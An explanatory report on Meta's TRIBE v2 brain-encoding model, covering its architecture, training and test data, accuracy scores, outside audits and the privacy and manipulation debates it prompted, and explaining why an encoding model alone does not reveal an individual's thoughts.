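# Privacy and manipulation concerns over Meta's TRIBE v2 brain-response model

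## The release, the podcast remarks and the warnings

TRIBE v2 is an AI model that takes a video, sound recording or text and predicts the brain activity a scanner would pick up in someone watching, listening or reading. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, released it on 26 March 2026 as a tool for neuroscience. The name is short for "trimodal brain encoder", after the three kinds of input. Running the model requires only a computer and a file, so users can get predictions without scanning a volunteer.

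Commentators worried about privacy, because a company that can predict what happens in people's brains may learn things about them that they never chose to share. They also worried about manipulation, because a company that depends on advertising might use predicted brain responses to make its content and ads harder to resist. In May 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reportedly mentioned the TRIBE project while discussing brain-computer interfaces in a podcast interview, which linked a research tool to the company's larger ambitions.

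### How researchers record and predict brain activity

TRIBE v2 imitates the measurements made by functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. A volunteer lies inside a large magnet while the scanner tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. When the neurons in a region work harder, more fresh blood flows there, so the oxygen signal is an indirect measure of their activity. In the paper behind the model, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) put the peak of the response about five seconds after a picture appears, and they acknowledge that fMRI cannot follow the firing of neurons from one millisecond to the next.

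The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, usually two or three millimetres on a side, and takes one reading per cube every second or so. Each voxel holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, so its reading reflects their combined activity and can't show what individual neurons are doing. Researchers often transfer readings from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to a standard map of its surface, whose points they call vertices. Using the same map for everyone lets them average the responses of many people.

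An encoding model predicts the brain's response to a stimulus. To build one, researchers scan people during hours of film or speech, describe each moment of the material in numbers, and fit a model that links those numbers to the reading at each voxel or vertex. They then test it on material they had held back. A decoding model starts from a measured brain response and guesses what the person saw, heard or meant. It therefore needs a recording from a person in a scanner or under some other sensor, whereas an encoding model, once built, needs only the film or speech.

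TRIBE v2 is an encoding model, but much of the public argument about it confuses encoding with decoding, which is what most people mean by mind reading. d'Ascoli and colleagues themselves distinguish their work from recent systems that reconstruct words or images from brain recordings.

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Brain researchers had mostly built a separate model for each experiment, and often for each volunteer. Stéphane d'Ascoli, the paper's first author, said in an interview for IBM Think's *The brain in the machine* that TRIBE is the first foundation model for brain encoding "trained across modalities, brain areas, subjects and tasks". The qualifiers matter because foundation models for other kinds of brain recording already existed.

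### The release of 26 March 2026

Meta's researchers had already built a smaller TRIBE, trained on low-resolution scans of four people. It came first among 263 teams in the 2025 Algonauts competition, a public contest in predicting brain responses to films. *Meta's mind-reading movie AI*, an issue of The Rundown AI's newsletter about that first model, raised an early version of the manipulation concern, suggesting that Meta was potentially "writing the instruction manual for neural-level addictive content". Its only argument was that the model could predict responses to a video before anyone plays it.

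Meta publicised the second version much more heavily than the first. Its *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) announced a research paper, code, model weights (the trained numbers that make the model work) and a demonstration website, all publicly available. The licence for the code and weights prohibits commercial use. heise online's *Meta FAIR* reported that the work came from the Paris team of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group. The researchers have since revised the paper, and the current version is dated 7 May 2026.

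Meta named three uses. Neuroscientists and clinical researchers could test theories without recruiting human subjects for every experiment, engineers could use what they learn about the brain to build better AI, and simulation could speed up work on neurological disorders. The paper describes how a team planning a scanning study could first run its films or pictures through the model, see which brain regions the model predicts will respond, and drop unpromising designs before paying for scanner time. heise online added the qualification that such research needs no test subjects "at least in a first step". According to IBM Think, the researchers themselves caution that the model's predictions still need experimental testing.

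Meta's most widely repeated description of the model was "digital twin of human neural activity". Digital Watch's *Meta unveils TRIBE v2 brain modelling AI* repeated it as fact, while heise online attributed it to the company. In engineering, a digital twin is a simulation of one particular object, such as a jet engine, that operators keep up to date with readings from that same object. TRIBE v2 is not tied to any individual in this way. Given a new film and no scans of the viewer, it approximates the average brain response of many viewers. A reader of the announcement could easily think that Meta had copied individual people's brains, which would make the privacy worry look far stronger than the model warrants.

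d'Ascoli and colleagues are more careful in the paper. There the phrase is "digital model", in quotation marks, and a list of limits comes with it. The model has no access to smell, balance or touch. It represents a static adult brain and leaves out development and illness. The authors call one limitation more fundamental than the rest: the model treats the brain as a "passive observer" and does not represent it as something that produces behaviour. For anyone worried about manipulation this is an important admission, because manipulation is about what people go on to do. TRIBE v2 predicts a response in the scanner and stops there.

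The announcement was also unclear about how many people's scans were used to train the model. Meta wrote of a dataset of "more than 700 healthy volunteers", and The Keyword, a marketing trade site, said the system was trained on scans of more than 700 participants. The paper's datasets cover 720 people, but the team trained the model on 25 of them, each scanned at length, and used the other 695 mainly to test how well it generalizes to new people. All the scans came from existing research collections.

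Meta's announcement did not discuss privacy, advertising or persuasion. This is weak evidence about the company's intentions, since a short research announcement would be unlikely to mention uses in advertising or persuasion whether Meta had none in mind or preferred not to publicize them. Within days, marketers had taken up the subject. By 30 March, Yesilyurt (2026) had published *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model Into a Free SEO Tool*, which describes search-engine marketing software he had built on the model.

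### What Wang said on Core Memory

Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems, and joined Meta in June 2025 as its first chief AI officer, according to the company's *Alexandr Wang* profile. He runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division responsible for Meta's most ambitious AI work. On 13 May 2026 he appeared on the technology podcast Core Memory with the journalists Ashlee Vance and Kylie Robison. The show billed the 83-minute episode, *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), as the first time Wang had spoken about Meta's new language model, Muse Spark, and about the company's AI plans over the previous year.

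TRIBE seems to have been a small part of the conversation. The show's description covers Wang's quarrel with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Meta's pay packages and its attempt to catch up with rivals, but does not mention brain research. *Alexandr Wang's First Meta Interview*, an AI-generated digest that goes through the interview topic by topic, does not mention TRIBE either.

The account of Wang's TRIBE remarks comes from *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, a summary by SuanNi, a community of AI developers, that the site BestHub condensed and republished. According to the summary, Wang was describing a future in which superintelligence brings worldwide abundance and connects with robots and with brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain directly to a machine. He reportedly cited TRIBE as a project that can predict brain responses "without personal data" and as a step towards joining digital and neural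 intelligence. The wording is SuanNi's, and the summary doesn't quote Wang on the subject, so it is evidence of the topic he raised and the general direction of his thinking, but very little evidence of his exact meaning.

The phrase "without personal data" could be true or false depending on its exact meaning. TRIBE v2 can make a prediction for a new audience without scanning anyone in it, but Meta's team built the model from recordings of volunteers' brains, which are personal data in the ordinary sense. Even the ability to predict without new scans may comfort people less than Wang presumably intended. Privacy rules usually give people some control when an organisation collects information about them, so a company that needs no information from a viewer has no occasion to ask for consent.

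The link he reportedly drew to brain-computer interfaces is also weaker than it sounds. These interfaces record signals from a living brain or send signals into it, and TRIBE v2 does neither. Knowledge gained from encoding models might eventually help engineers design better interfaces, but this is still speculative.

Another Meta project, Brain2Qwerty v2, fits the description better. The Mexican newspaper Tribuna reported on 1 July, in *Meta desarrolla tecnología para leer tu mente sin necesidad de implantes cerebrales* (2026), that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had presented the system, which turns brain signals into coherent sentences without an implant. It is a decoder that produces a person's sentences from recordings of that person's brain activity, and it raises questions about mental privacy that TRIBE v2 does not raise in the same form. Both projects belong to Meta and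 became public within about three months of each other, so confusion between them is understandable. But success with Brain2Qwerty is not evidence that TRIBE v2 can read anyone's thoughts.

### The warnings and the cooler readings

From the start, some of the coverage did not clearly distinguish encoding from decoding. Neuroscience News' *Meta's TRIBE AI* described the model as designed to "predict and decode" how the brain processes what people see and hear, and compared its resolution with that of earlier "neural decoding models". The article also spelled out the acronym differently from Meta. The word "decode" raises the privacy concern because a reader who takes it literally will conclude that Meta can now recover thoughts from brains.

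The newsletter issue *Meta Open-Sources TRIBE v2* made the case for alarm more explicitly. It praised the model's possible value for paralysed and non-verbal people, but argued that a system able to predict "exact neural responses" to media creates "unprecedented questions about cognitive privacy", and then discussed highly optimised advertising. Its argument was that if an AI can predict precisely how a human brain will react to a piece of media, whoever owns the AI can tune the media to the brain.

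The newsletter's condition, as worded, does not hold. On the best of the four test datasets, the correlation between TRIBE v2's predictions and the group-average response was about 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is a strong result for the field but far from exact. The newsletter's conclusion might still hold with imprecise predictions, because an advertiser choosing between two versions of a commercial would profit from a forecast only slightly better than the advertising agency's own guess. But that conclusion also depends on predicted brain responses tracking what people click on, buy or believe, and the newsletter gives no reason to think they do.

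The Keyword discussed the same possibility as an opportunity for marketers. It noted that Meta had not positioned TRIBE v2 as an advertising tool, but said the appeal was that a company could evaluate an advertisement by its predicted effect on the brain before any live audience saw it. The Keyword presented this as a possible future, which was a fair description a week after the release.

A careful early response, Naveen's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, appeared in the Indian newspaper *The Goan* on 13 May, the same day as Wang's interview. Naveen wrote that the model takes in a stimulus and predicts a blood-oxygen signal, and that it cannot in its present form read mental states. He called the surveillance worry "real but narrower than commonly imagined", because an fMRI scanner costs millions and fills a room, which makes it impossible to use on someone in secret.

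Naveen's own concern is longer-term. He expects progress on models like TRIBE v2 to speed up decoding with lighter equipment, such as EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, and fNIRS, which shines near-infrared light through the skull. Companies already sell consumer devices in this area, and consent is harder to guarantee there than in a hospital scanner. Researchers can use an encoding model for decoding by running it on many candidate sentences or images and keeping the one whose predicted response best fits a recording of someone's brain. It is much less clear how far a model trained on slow fMRI signals would help with EEG, which measures something quite different, and Naveen gives no evidence on this.

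He was also ambivalent about Meta's decision to publish the weights. Open release keeps three or four laboratories from owning the technology, but it also gives every later developer a starting point and makes it hard to say who is responsible for what they build. He asked for three measures: disclosure of the training data behind any brain-encoding model in clinical or commercial use, audits and restricted access when someone further trains such a model on identifiable people's brain data, and regulation that clearly separates encoding research from the deployment of decoders.

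Other sceptics doubted the science more than the ethics. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told IBM Think that people confuse AI systems' ability to predict with the ability to understand. Karl Friston of University College London said that large generative models "cannot advance our understanding of the brain", because to understand something is to explain it. A model that explains nothing could still be a threat, though. Scientists want explanations from it, but someone trying to hold an audience's attention needs only predictions, provided they concern the right thing.

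Meta appears not to have answered the warnings directly. The closest thing to a reply is an IBM Think interview in which two of the paper's authors discussed their aims. Jean-Rémi King, a researcher at Meta, spoke of unifying a fragmented science and, with more enthusiasm, of medical benefits: earlier detection of neurological disorders, treatment better suited to the patient and less dependence on expensive scanners. d'Ascoli said that "we are only starting to scratch the surface of applications". In the published interview, neither researcher promised that Meta would keep the model away from its advertising business or recommendation systems, and neither hinted that it would not. Researchers' statements about their aims would not bind the company in any case.

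### Four separate questions

The warnings run several complaints together, and a fact that settles one of them can leave the rest untouched.

The concern about mind reading and cognitive privacy is that the model might expose a person's mind. The ready-made model predicts an average response, so the concern depends on whether a prediction about viewers in general reveals anything about a particular viewer. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small amount of new data, may change the answer. d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned it on up to an hour of scans per person, and its predictions for those individuals improved.

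Apart from Naveen's call for disclosure of training data, almost none of the reactions mention the people who were scanned, yet they are the only people whose brain recordings Meta is known to have used for TRIBE v2. They had volunteered for studies by other research teams. Whether they were treated properly depends largely on what they agreed to, who may reuse their scans, and whether a commercial company's model falls within that agreement.

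Whether anyone can use the model to manipulate people is a separate question, and doing so would not require mind reading. A company could produce a thousand versions of a short clip, run each through the model, and show the public the version with the strongest predicted response in a chosen brain region. It would learn nothing about any individual viewer by doing this. Any complaint from viewers would be about influence, and its merit would depend on whether the method changes behaviour and on what separates manipulation from the ordinary craft of making things people want to watch.

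It is unclear whether any law applies to TRIBE v2. Some legislatures have already added neural data to their privacy laws, so Naveen's view that the vocabulary for governing predictive brain models did not yet exist goes too far. But those laws typically cover information obtained by measuring a person's nervous system, while TRIBE v2 predicts the brain responses of people whom nobody has measured.

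## How TRIBE v2 turns a video into a predicted brain response

TRIBE v2's only input when it makes a prediction is the clip, so it can make predictions about people nobody has scanned. Three existing AI models first turn the clip's pictures, sounds and words into long lists of numbers. Another network, the only part that Meta's team trained on brain scans, then converts those lists into predicted fMRI readings. d'Ascoli and colleagues give the details in their methods section. A 20-second clip in which a man walks into a kitchen, drops a plate and mutters "not again" can serve as an example.

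### Describing the clip in numbers

The software extracts the soundtrack, transcribes the speech and records when each word occurs. From then on it works in half-second steps, collecting separate descriptions of the pictures, the sound and the words for each step.

V-JEPA 2, a model Meta had trained on video, provides the description of the pictures. At every step it receives 64 frames spread over the previous four seconds, so its input when the plate hits the floor still includes the fall. It cuts the frames into small patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch. Meta's team then averaged the lists across the whole picture, because keeping them separate would have made the data too large to handle. Averaging preserves much of the information about what is on screen but loses information about where it is. d'Ascoli and colleagues expected this loss to worsen predictions for the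 first visual areas of the cortex, where each neuron responds to one small part of the scene.

Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0, a speech model, converts the soundtrack into numbers in stretches of up to a minute. The numbers for any one moment depend on the sound both before and after it, so those for the second before the crash can already reflect the crash, which a real listener would not yet have heard. Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model similar to those behind chatbots, processes each spoken word together with up to 1,024 of the words before it. The numbers for "again" would therefore change if the man had just been talking about a burglary.

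Meta's team kept all three models frozen, meaning it did not adjust them to brain data. This helps to explain how scans of a few people could be enough. V-JEPA 2, Wav2Vec-BERT and Llama already produce different numbers for a face and a landscape, or for speech and a slamming door, so the scans are needed only to link those numbers to blood flow in particular places.

### From the description to a map of the brain

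The software shrinks each of the three descriptions to 384 numbers and joins them, which gives 1,152 numbers for every half second. These go into a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It has eight layers, takes in 100 seconds at a time, and lets the result for one moment depend on other moments. During training, the team blanked out each kind of input 30% of the time so the model would still work on a silent film or a podcast. They also shifted the brain recordings by five seconds to allow for the slow rise of the blood-oxygen signal.

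The last layer produces one value per second for each of 20,484 vertices on the standard map of the cortex. Each value is a weighted sum of the 1,152 numbers the transformer outputs. Because brains differ, the team gave every training volunteer a separate set of weights, about 23.6 million per person. About one time in ten, the software instead used a single shared set, which d'Ascoli and colleagues call the "unseen subject" layer.

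Training adjusted the network to reduce the mean squared error, the average of (predicted − measured)² over all the readings. If three people's readings at some moment are 0, 1 and 5, the single guess with the smallest total squared error is 2, their mean. A layer that receives no information about whose brain it is predicting therefore tends towards the average response. The released software uses such a layer, and the instructions in Meta's *TRIBE v2* code release describe the predictions as those of the "average" subject.

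For the kitchen clip, the output is a table of 20 rows and 20,484 columns, or 409,680 numbers. Each number is the predicted signal at one vertex, measured in standard deviations above or below its usual level. The values are mostly small. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) reports that 95% of the values for Meta's 52-second demonstration video lay between about −0.35 and 0.54.

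Blood flow spreads the response to each event over several seconds, and the transformer also draws on the surrounding material. Row 12 of the table therefore shouldn't be read as the brain's reaction to second 12 of the clip, according to Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, a guide for researchers who want to run the model. A user who sees a peak near the broken plate can't tell from the table alone whether the crash, the fall or the muttering produced it.

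Meta advertised a 70-fold increase in resolution over similar models. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images, sounds* gave the figure as 70,000 voxels, compared with 1,000 for the first TRIBE. But the current version of the paper gives 20,484 surface vertices and 8,802 voxels from deeper structures, which together are about 29 times the first TRIBE's 1,000.

Nasirzadeh Orang and While ran TRIBE v2 on 120 three-second clips in about an hour, using one graphics processor. At that rate, someone could get predictions for a thousand versions of a three-second advertisement in a little over eight hours.

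### Twenty-five people for training, 695 for testing

The scans came from eight research collections, four for training the model and four for testing it on new people.

| Collection | Use | People | Hours of fMRI | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | 4 | 268.7 | *Friends* and four films |
| BoldMoments | Training | 10 | 61.9 | Three-second video clips |
| Lebel2023 | Training | 8 | 85.8 | Podcast stories |
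| Wen2017 | Training | 3 | 35.2 | Silent video clips |
| **All training data** | | **25** | **451.6** | |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Testing | 86 | 160.6 | Full-length films |
| Le Petit Prince | Testing | 112 | 180.2 | An audiobook |
| Narratives | Testing | 321 | 146.6 | Spoken stories |
| Human Connectome Project | Testing | 176 | 178.7 | Films |
| **All test data** | | **695** | **666.1** | |

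The Decoder and an otherwise careful study by Nasirzadeh Orang and While both wrongly count all 720 people as training subjects. The mistake is easy to make because the TRIBE v2 paper's abstract does not separate training from testing.

The true split makes the test results more impressive, since the 695 people played no part in building the ready-made model. But it also means that the "average" subject is based on a narrow sample, because four people, watching mostly one American sitcom, supplied nearly 60% of the training hours. The team split the data this way because earlier work had found that many hours from a few people train a better encoding model than a few hours from many, while the tests required a reliable group average, which takes many people.

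### What a correlation of 0.4 means

The encoding score is a Pearson correlation, a standard measure of how closely two curves rise and fall together. If p is the predicted reading at each second, m the measured one, and p̄ and m̄ their averages over time, then

r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

The researchers compute r at each place in the brain for material they held back from training, then average the results. A model scores well if its predictions go up and down at the right moments. Multiplying every prediction by ten would leave r unchanged, so a good score doesn't show that the model gets the size of a response right. This matters to anyone who wants to rank two clips by how strongly the brain will respond.

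Scores in this field are low by everyday standards. The first TRIBE won the 2025 Algonauts competition with an average of 0.2146, ahead of 0.2096 for the runner-up. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model, which had trained mainly on *Friends*, scored 0.32 on a new season of the series, 0.26 on *Pulp Fiction* and 0.17 on a silent Charlie Chaplin film. Accuracy fell by almost half as the material became less like the training data, even though the entry combined the predictions of 1,000 separately trained networks.

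Such scores fall short of 1 partly because of the recordings. If someone watches the same film twice, the two scans will differ because the scanner is noisy and the viewer's mind wanders. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains that no encoding model can reach a perfect score on recordings with variation that the stimulus does not cause. Researchers call the best achievable score the noise ceiling, and they have to estimate it because nobody has access to the noise-free signal.

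For the first TRIBE, d'Ascoli and colleagues estimated the ceiling from two films that each volunteer had watched twice. If the two recordings correlate at ρ, the ceiling is √[2/(1 + 1/ρ)]. With a ρ of 0.2, even a perfect model could score only about 0.58. Dividing TRIBE's scores by the ceiling gave an average of 0.54, which they described in their 2025 paper as 54% of the explainable variance. This overstates the share, because a correlation has to be squared to give a share of variance, and 0.54 squared is about 0.29.

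TRIBE v2 predicts the average response of everyone in a test collection who saw or heard the same thing, whereas the first model predicted one person's noisy scan. The best correlation that d'Ascoli and colleagues report, near 0.4, comes from the Human Connectome Project films, which 176 people watched in an unusually powerful scanner. Squaring that correlation gives 0.16, so the predictions account for roughly 16% of the variation in the group's average response over time.

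The claim that the model outperforms a real brain scan comes from the same test. d'Ascoli and colleagues correlated each volunteer's recording with the group average, and the median correlation was about half of TRIBE v2's. The Decoder's introduction said the model's prediction often matched the typical response better than "any single person's scan", but the paper claims this only for most individuals.

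An imprecise model can match the group's average response better than a real recording does. Suppose that 5% of the variance in one person's recording comes from a response that all viewers share, and the other 95% from personal differences and noise. Averaging 175 such recordings preserves the shared part and shrinks the rest to about half a percent of the original variance, so the average is about nine-tenths shared response. A single recording correlates with that average at only about 0.2, which is close to what the team found for the median volunteer. A model that adds no noise can beat that with only a rough prediction of the shared response.

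So the comparison holds only for estimating the group's average response, where anything peculiar to one person counts as error. Someone who wants to know how a particular viewer responded needs those individual differences, which are present in that viewer's scan but not in the ready-made model's output. Further training on a person's own scans narrows the gap between the two.

Under the same assumptions, a perfect model of the shared response would score about 0.95, which suggests that noise is not the main reason TRIBE v2 scores only 0.4. The real maximum is probably lower, because the score is an average over the whole cortex, parts of which may hardly respond to films. Still, TRIBE v2 apparently misses much of what viewers' brain responses have in common.

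### Simpler models, newer models and more data

To find out what the transformer contributes, d'Ascoli and colleagues built a simpler model that used the same descriptions from V-JEPA 2, Wav2Vec-BERT and Llama but replaced the transformer with a weighted sum over nine consecutive readings. TRIBE v2 outperformed it on held-back material from all four training collections. The "several-fold improvements" in the paper's abstract seem to refer to a less even comparison, between TRIBE v2 fine-tuned on a small amount of data from new people and linear models trained from scratch on the same data.

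In the first TRIBE, removing the transformer lowered the model's score from 0.31 to 0.23. A version with only video scored 0.25, one with only sound 0.24 and one with only text 0.22, while one with both text and video reached 0.30. In TRIBE v2, combining the inputs helped most where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet, a region that brings together information from several senses. The gain there was up to 50% over the best single input.

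Scanner signals drift slowly over a session, and a model with a 100-second window can raise its score by predicting the drift instead of the brain's response. As a precaution, the team removed the drift from the TRIBE v2 data, which lowered the model's scores. They had not done this for Algonauts, so scores for the two versions are not directly comparable.

The effect of more data is the most important result for predicting how accurate models like this could become. As the researchers increased the hours of training scans per person in the *Friends* collection, accuracy rose in a straight line on a logarithmic scale and showed no sign of levelling off. People who expect much more accurate models can cite this trend, but it also implies diminishing returns. Going from 20 to 40 hours per person improves accuracy about as much as going from 10 to 20, and the next equal improvement requires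 another 40 hours in a scanner. The collection contains about 67 hours per person, so extending the trend beyond that is a guess, and the noise ceiling must eventually flatten it.

Adding more scans does not always help, either. In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) trained a speech-only model on six people watching *Friends*, and found that adding a large set of podcast recordings did not consistently improve it. Their model is about 80 times smaller than TRIBE v2, yet it predicted average responses to speech more accurately across 324 new listeners. The comparison favours a speech-only model, since TRIBE v2 had to work without pictures. Even so, two academics outperformed Meta's model on this task within four months of its release, so restricting that model would not be enough to prevent predictions of this kind.

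### Repeating classic experiments on the computer

A model could score well on films by learning only a few crude regularities, such as a general rise in brain activity whenever someone speaks. d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore used TRIBE v2 to simulate well-known laboratory experiments, and compared its predictions with the Individual Brain Charting project's scans of volunteers who did the real experiments.

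In the vision tests, TRIBE v2 processed pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, each shown for one second, with a new picture every eight seconds. Its predicted response to faces, minus its predicted response to the other categories, peaked in the fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. The same subtraction for places, bodies and written characters produced peaks in the areas that neuroscientists associate with them.

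To test the model on language, the team converted written sentences into synthetic speech. The model predicted a stronger response to speech than to other sounds in the brain's language areas. The predicted difference between full sentences and lists of words was weighted towards the left hemisphere, as in real listeners. The model also predicted a stronger response to sentences about emotional pain than to sentences about physical pain in two regions that the real experiment had identified, including the temporo-parietal junction.

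The model was not given these regions' specialities during training, so the results are good evidence that it captures more than general arousal. But neuroscientists already knew about these effects, and a simulated experiment is most useful when nobody has run the real one. Success on famous effects, which tend to be large and reliable, may not carry over to subtle ones.

In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, outside researchers Bladon and Bent (2026) checked the model by starting with random images and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the predicted response in one brain region at a time. For the face area, all five attempts produced eyes, noses and jaw lines. For a motion area, the still images turned into streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. The result for the place area was less convincing, with parallel lines that were not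 recognisable as a building or a landscape.

Nasirzadeh Orang and While tested a harder case. Earlier researchers had scanned 20 people reading two kinds of chart, one made of bubbles and one shaped like a three-dimensional surface, and had found 14 places in the cortex that responded more strongly to one kind than the other. TRIBE v2 correctly predicted which chart produced the stronger response in 11 of the 14. Random guessing would do at least as well about 3% of the time. The predictions agreed best with the scans in visual regions, while several of the predicted differences in the frontal lobe were close to zero. In one region involved in spatial processing, the model predicted a stronger response to the wrong chart.

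The chart test was somewhat unfair because the model was trained on video but given still images. Meta's *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) acknowledges that still images are well outside the model's training data. But the same problem will arise whenever users give it a poster or a thumbnail.

### An audit of the sensory maps

The most pointed outside test of TRIBE v2 concerns the averaging step in the video description. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) checks TRIBE v2's predictions for two maps found in real brains. The visual cortex has a map of the scene, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the picture and whatever appears on the left drives the right hemisphere. The auditory cortex has a similar map of sound frequency, from low to high.

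He used the stimuli that neuroscientists use to find these maps in people, including rotating checkerboard wedges, patterns confined to one side of the screen and sweeping tones. Before running TRIBE v2, he tested his analysis on an artificial stand-in for the model. The analysis found the maps when he had built them in, and found neither a left-right map nor a frequency map when he had not. A faulty method is therefore unlikely to explain his TRIBE v2 results.

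Strawa found no map of visual angle in TRIBE v2. Moving a pattern to the opposite side of the screen changed the response of the first visual area by 2.73 standard deviations in the stand-in with planted maps, but by only 0.05 in TRIBE v2, which was indistinguishable from zero. The angles at which visual points responded best had a correlation of −0.02 with the human atlas. Strawa repeated the test with different wedges, screen sizes and soundtracks and got the same result. A weak map of distance from the centre of the picture appeared or disappeared depending on how he drew the rings, and he considers that question unresolved.

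Strawa found no frequency map either. Preferred frequencies across the auditory cortex varied by only 0.14 of an octave, less than two piano keys, compared with two octaves in the stand-in with planted maps. This was more surprising, because Meta's team did not average the sound description in the same way. Strawa suggests several possible causes, such as training data dominated by speech and film sound, but he can't tell from his audit which is responsible.

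His motion test gave a different result. He compared moving dots with still ones and picked out the 1% of vertices with the strongest preference for movement. Of these, 22% fell inside MT+, the brain's motion area. That is more than 50 times chance, since MT+ covers just 0.42% of the cortex. When he removed the silent soundtrack from his videos, the share fell to 10.7%, still about 25 times chance. A silent soundtrack should be irrelevant, so its effect on the numbers is a concern for anyone comparing two clips.

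Strawa worked alone and without funding, and he inferred the cause of the missing visual map from Meta's description without altering the model to test it. Still, the finding fits what d'Ascoli and colleagues expected from averaging, and it doesn't contradict the face and motion results. TRIBE v2's predictions depend on what is in a picture but depend little on where it is. An advertiser could reasonably use the model to predict whether a clip will engage the face area. The advertiser could also use it to compare placing a product on the left or the right of the frame, but the resulting numbers would have little to do with how a visual cortex handles position. More training would probably not fix this, because the information about position is lost before it reaches the part of the model that learns.

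### Deep structures, fast events and the viewer's purpose

Worries about manipulation often centre on reward and emotion. Two of the brain structures that neuroscientists most often link to these, the nucleus accumbens and the amygdala, lie beneath the cortex. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a version of the model for eight subcortical regions. Its scores there were two to three times lower than in the cortex, though still better than chance in most areas. The standard released model leaves these regions out, so a marketer who downloads it gets no prediction for the accumbens. Meta does include a script for training a version that covers the subcortical regions.

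The lateral ventricles, one of the eight regions, are fluid-filled cavities with no neurons, yet the team reports that text and sound contribute to predictions in parts of them. Some of what the model predicts, in the other regions too, may therefore be a side effect of breathing, blood flow or signal from neighbouring tissue.

The slowness of fMRI also limits the model's practical use. A cut between shots, a change in tone of voice or a brief surprise is over long before the blood-oxygen signal peaks, so TRIBE v2 is poorly suited to fine-tuning the timing of an edit.

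TRIBE v2 treats the viewer as a passive observer, so it doesn't account for what the viewer is trying to do. The volunteers in the chart study were answering questions about what they saw, and Nasirzadeh Orang and While found no straightforward way to give TRIBE v2 the same task. They suspect that this partly explains the weak results in the frontal lobe, which helps people hold information in mind and choose a response. The same gap would affect a prediction about an advertisement, because TRIBE v2 returns identical numbers whether the viewer is comparing prices or waiting for a bus.

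## Whether the model reveals anything about a particular person

People who worry that TRIBE v2 could read minds reason that it predicts people's brain responses, and that these responses carry private mental content, such as what someone is picturing or how they feel. They conclude that the model exposes this content.

The premise about mental content is broadly true. Scientific American's *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity* describes mind captioning, a technique that turns a recording of someone's brain activity into a sentence about what that person is seeing or imagining. But in that premise, "brain responses" means responses measured in a particular person, as in mind captioning, while in the premise about TRIBE v2 it means responses the model calculates for viewers in general.

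Suppose Ana and Ben watch the same documentary about divorce, and Ana's parents are separating. Their brain scans might well differ for that reason. TRIBE v2 predicts a single average response to the documentary, and its prediction would be the same if neither of them had watched it. Nobody could work out from that prediction whose parents are separating. A more accurate version of the released model would still predict only the average response. If Meta knows that Ana watched the documentary, it does know something private about her, but it learned that from its viewing records.

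Mental privacy is a person's control over what others learn about their thoughts, feelings and brain activity. Someone who knows that most viewers find a documentary upsetting can guess that one viewer, Ana, was upset, and may well be right, but they would have guessed the same about any other viewer. To learn something about Ana, they need evidence that would have been different if she had been different, and the released model provides no such evidence.

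A company that treated the average response as a fact about Ana could misjudge her, and a guess that is nearly always right might feel as intrusive as a measurement. But people often care most about hiding the ways in which they differ from others, and a guess from the average misses those differences. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people arranged faces. Predictions based on the whole population had a correlation of 0.302 with an individual's choices. Adding the person's own earlier choices raised the correlation to 0.352, while adding somebody else's lowered it to 0.259. Most of the predictive accuracy came from the average, and personal information helped only when it came from the person being predicted.

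### How an encoding model can help to read a scan

The argument becomes much stronger once somebody puts Ana in a scanner. A researcher who has her recording can use Bayes' rule to work back from the response to the stimulus:

P(stimulus | response) ∝ P(response | stimulus) × P(stimulus)

The left side is the probability that she heard a certain sentence, given the recorded response. The last term, the prior, is how probable that sentence was before anyone looked at the recording, and a language model can supply it. The middle term, the likelihood, comes from the encoding model, which predicts the response that each candidate sentence should produce. The closer the recording is to that prediction, the higher the likelihood. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the researcher multiplies the two terms for every candidate and then scales the results to add up to 1.

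Suppose there are only three candidates:

| Sentence | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability after the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog wants to go out | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.30 |
| The soup is burning | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.024 | 0.60 |
| The funeral is on Friday | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

Before the scan, the sentence about the dog was the best guess. The recording fits the sentence about the soup four times better, which puts it ahead. Without a recording, the researcher has nothing to compare the predictions with, so all three sentences get the same likelihood and their probabilities return to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Even if TRIBE v2 predicted the response to every sentence perfectly, the researcher would still have only the prior, which is a guess about people in general.

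A noisy recording or a weak encoding model is nearly as unhelpful to the researcher. If the likelihoods were 0.050, 0.055 and 0.050, the probabilities would be 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10, and the dog would still be the most likely.

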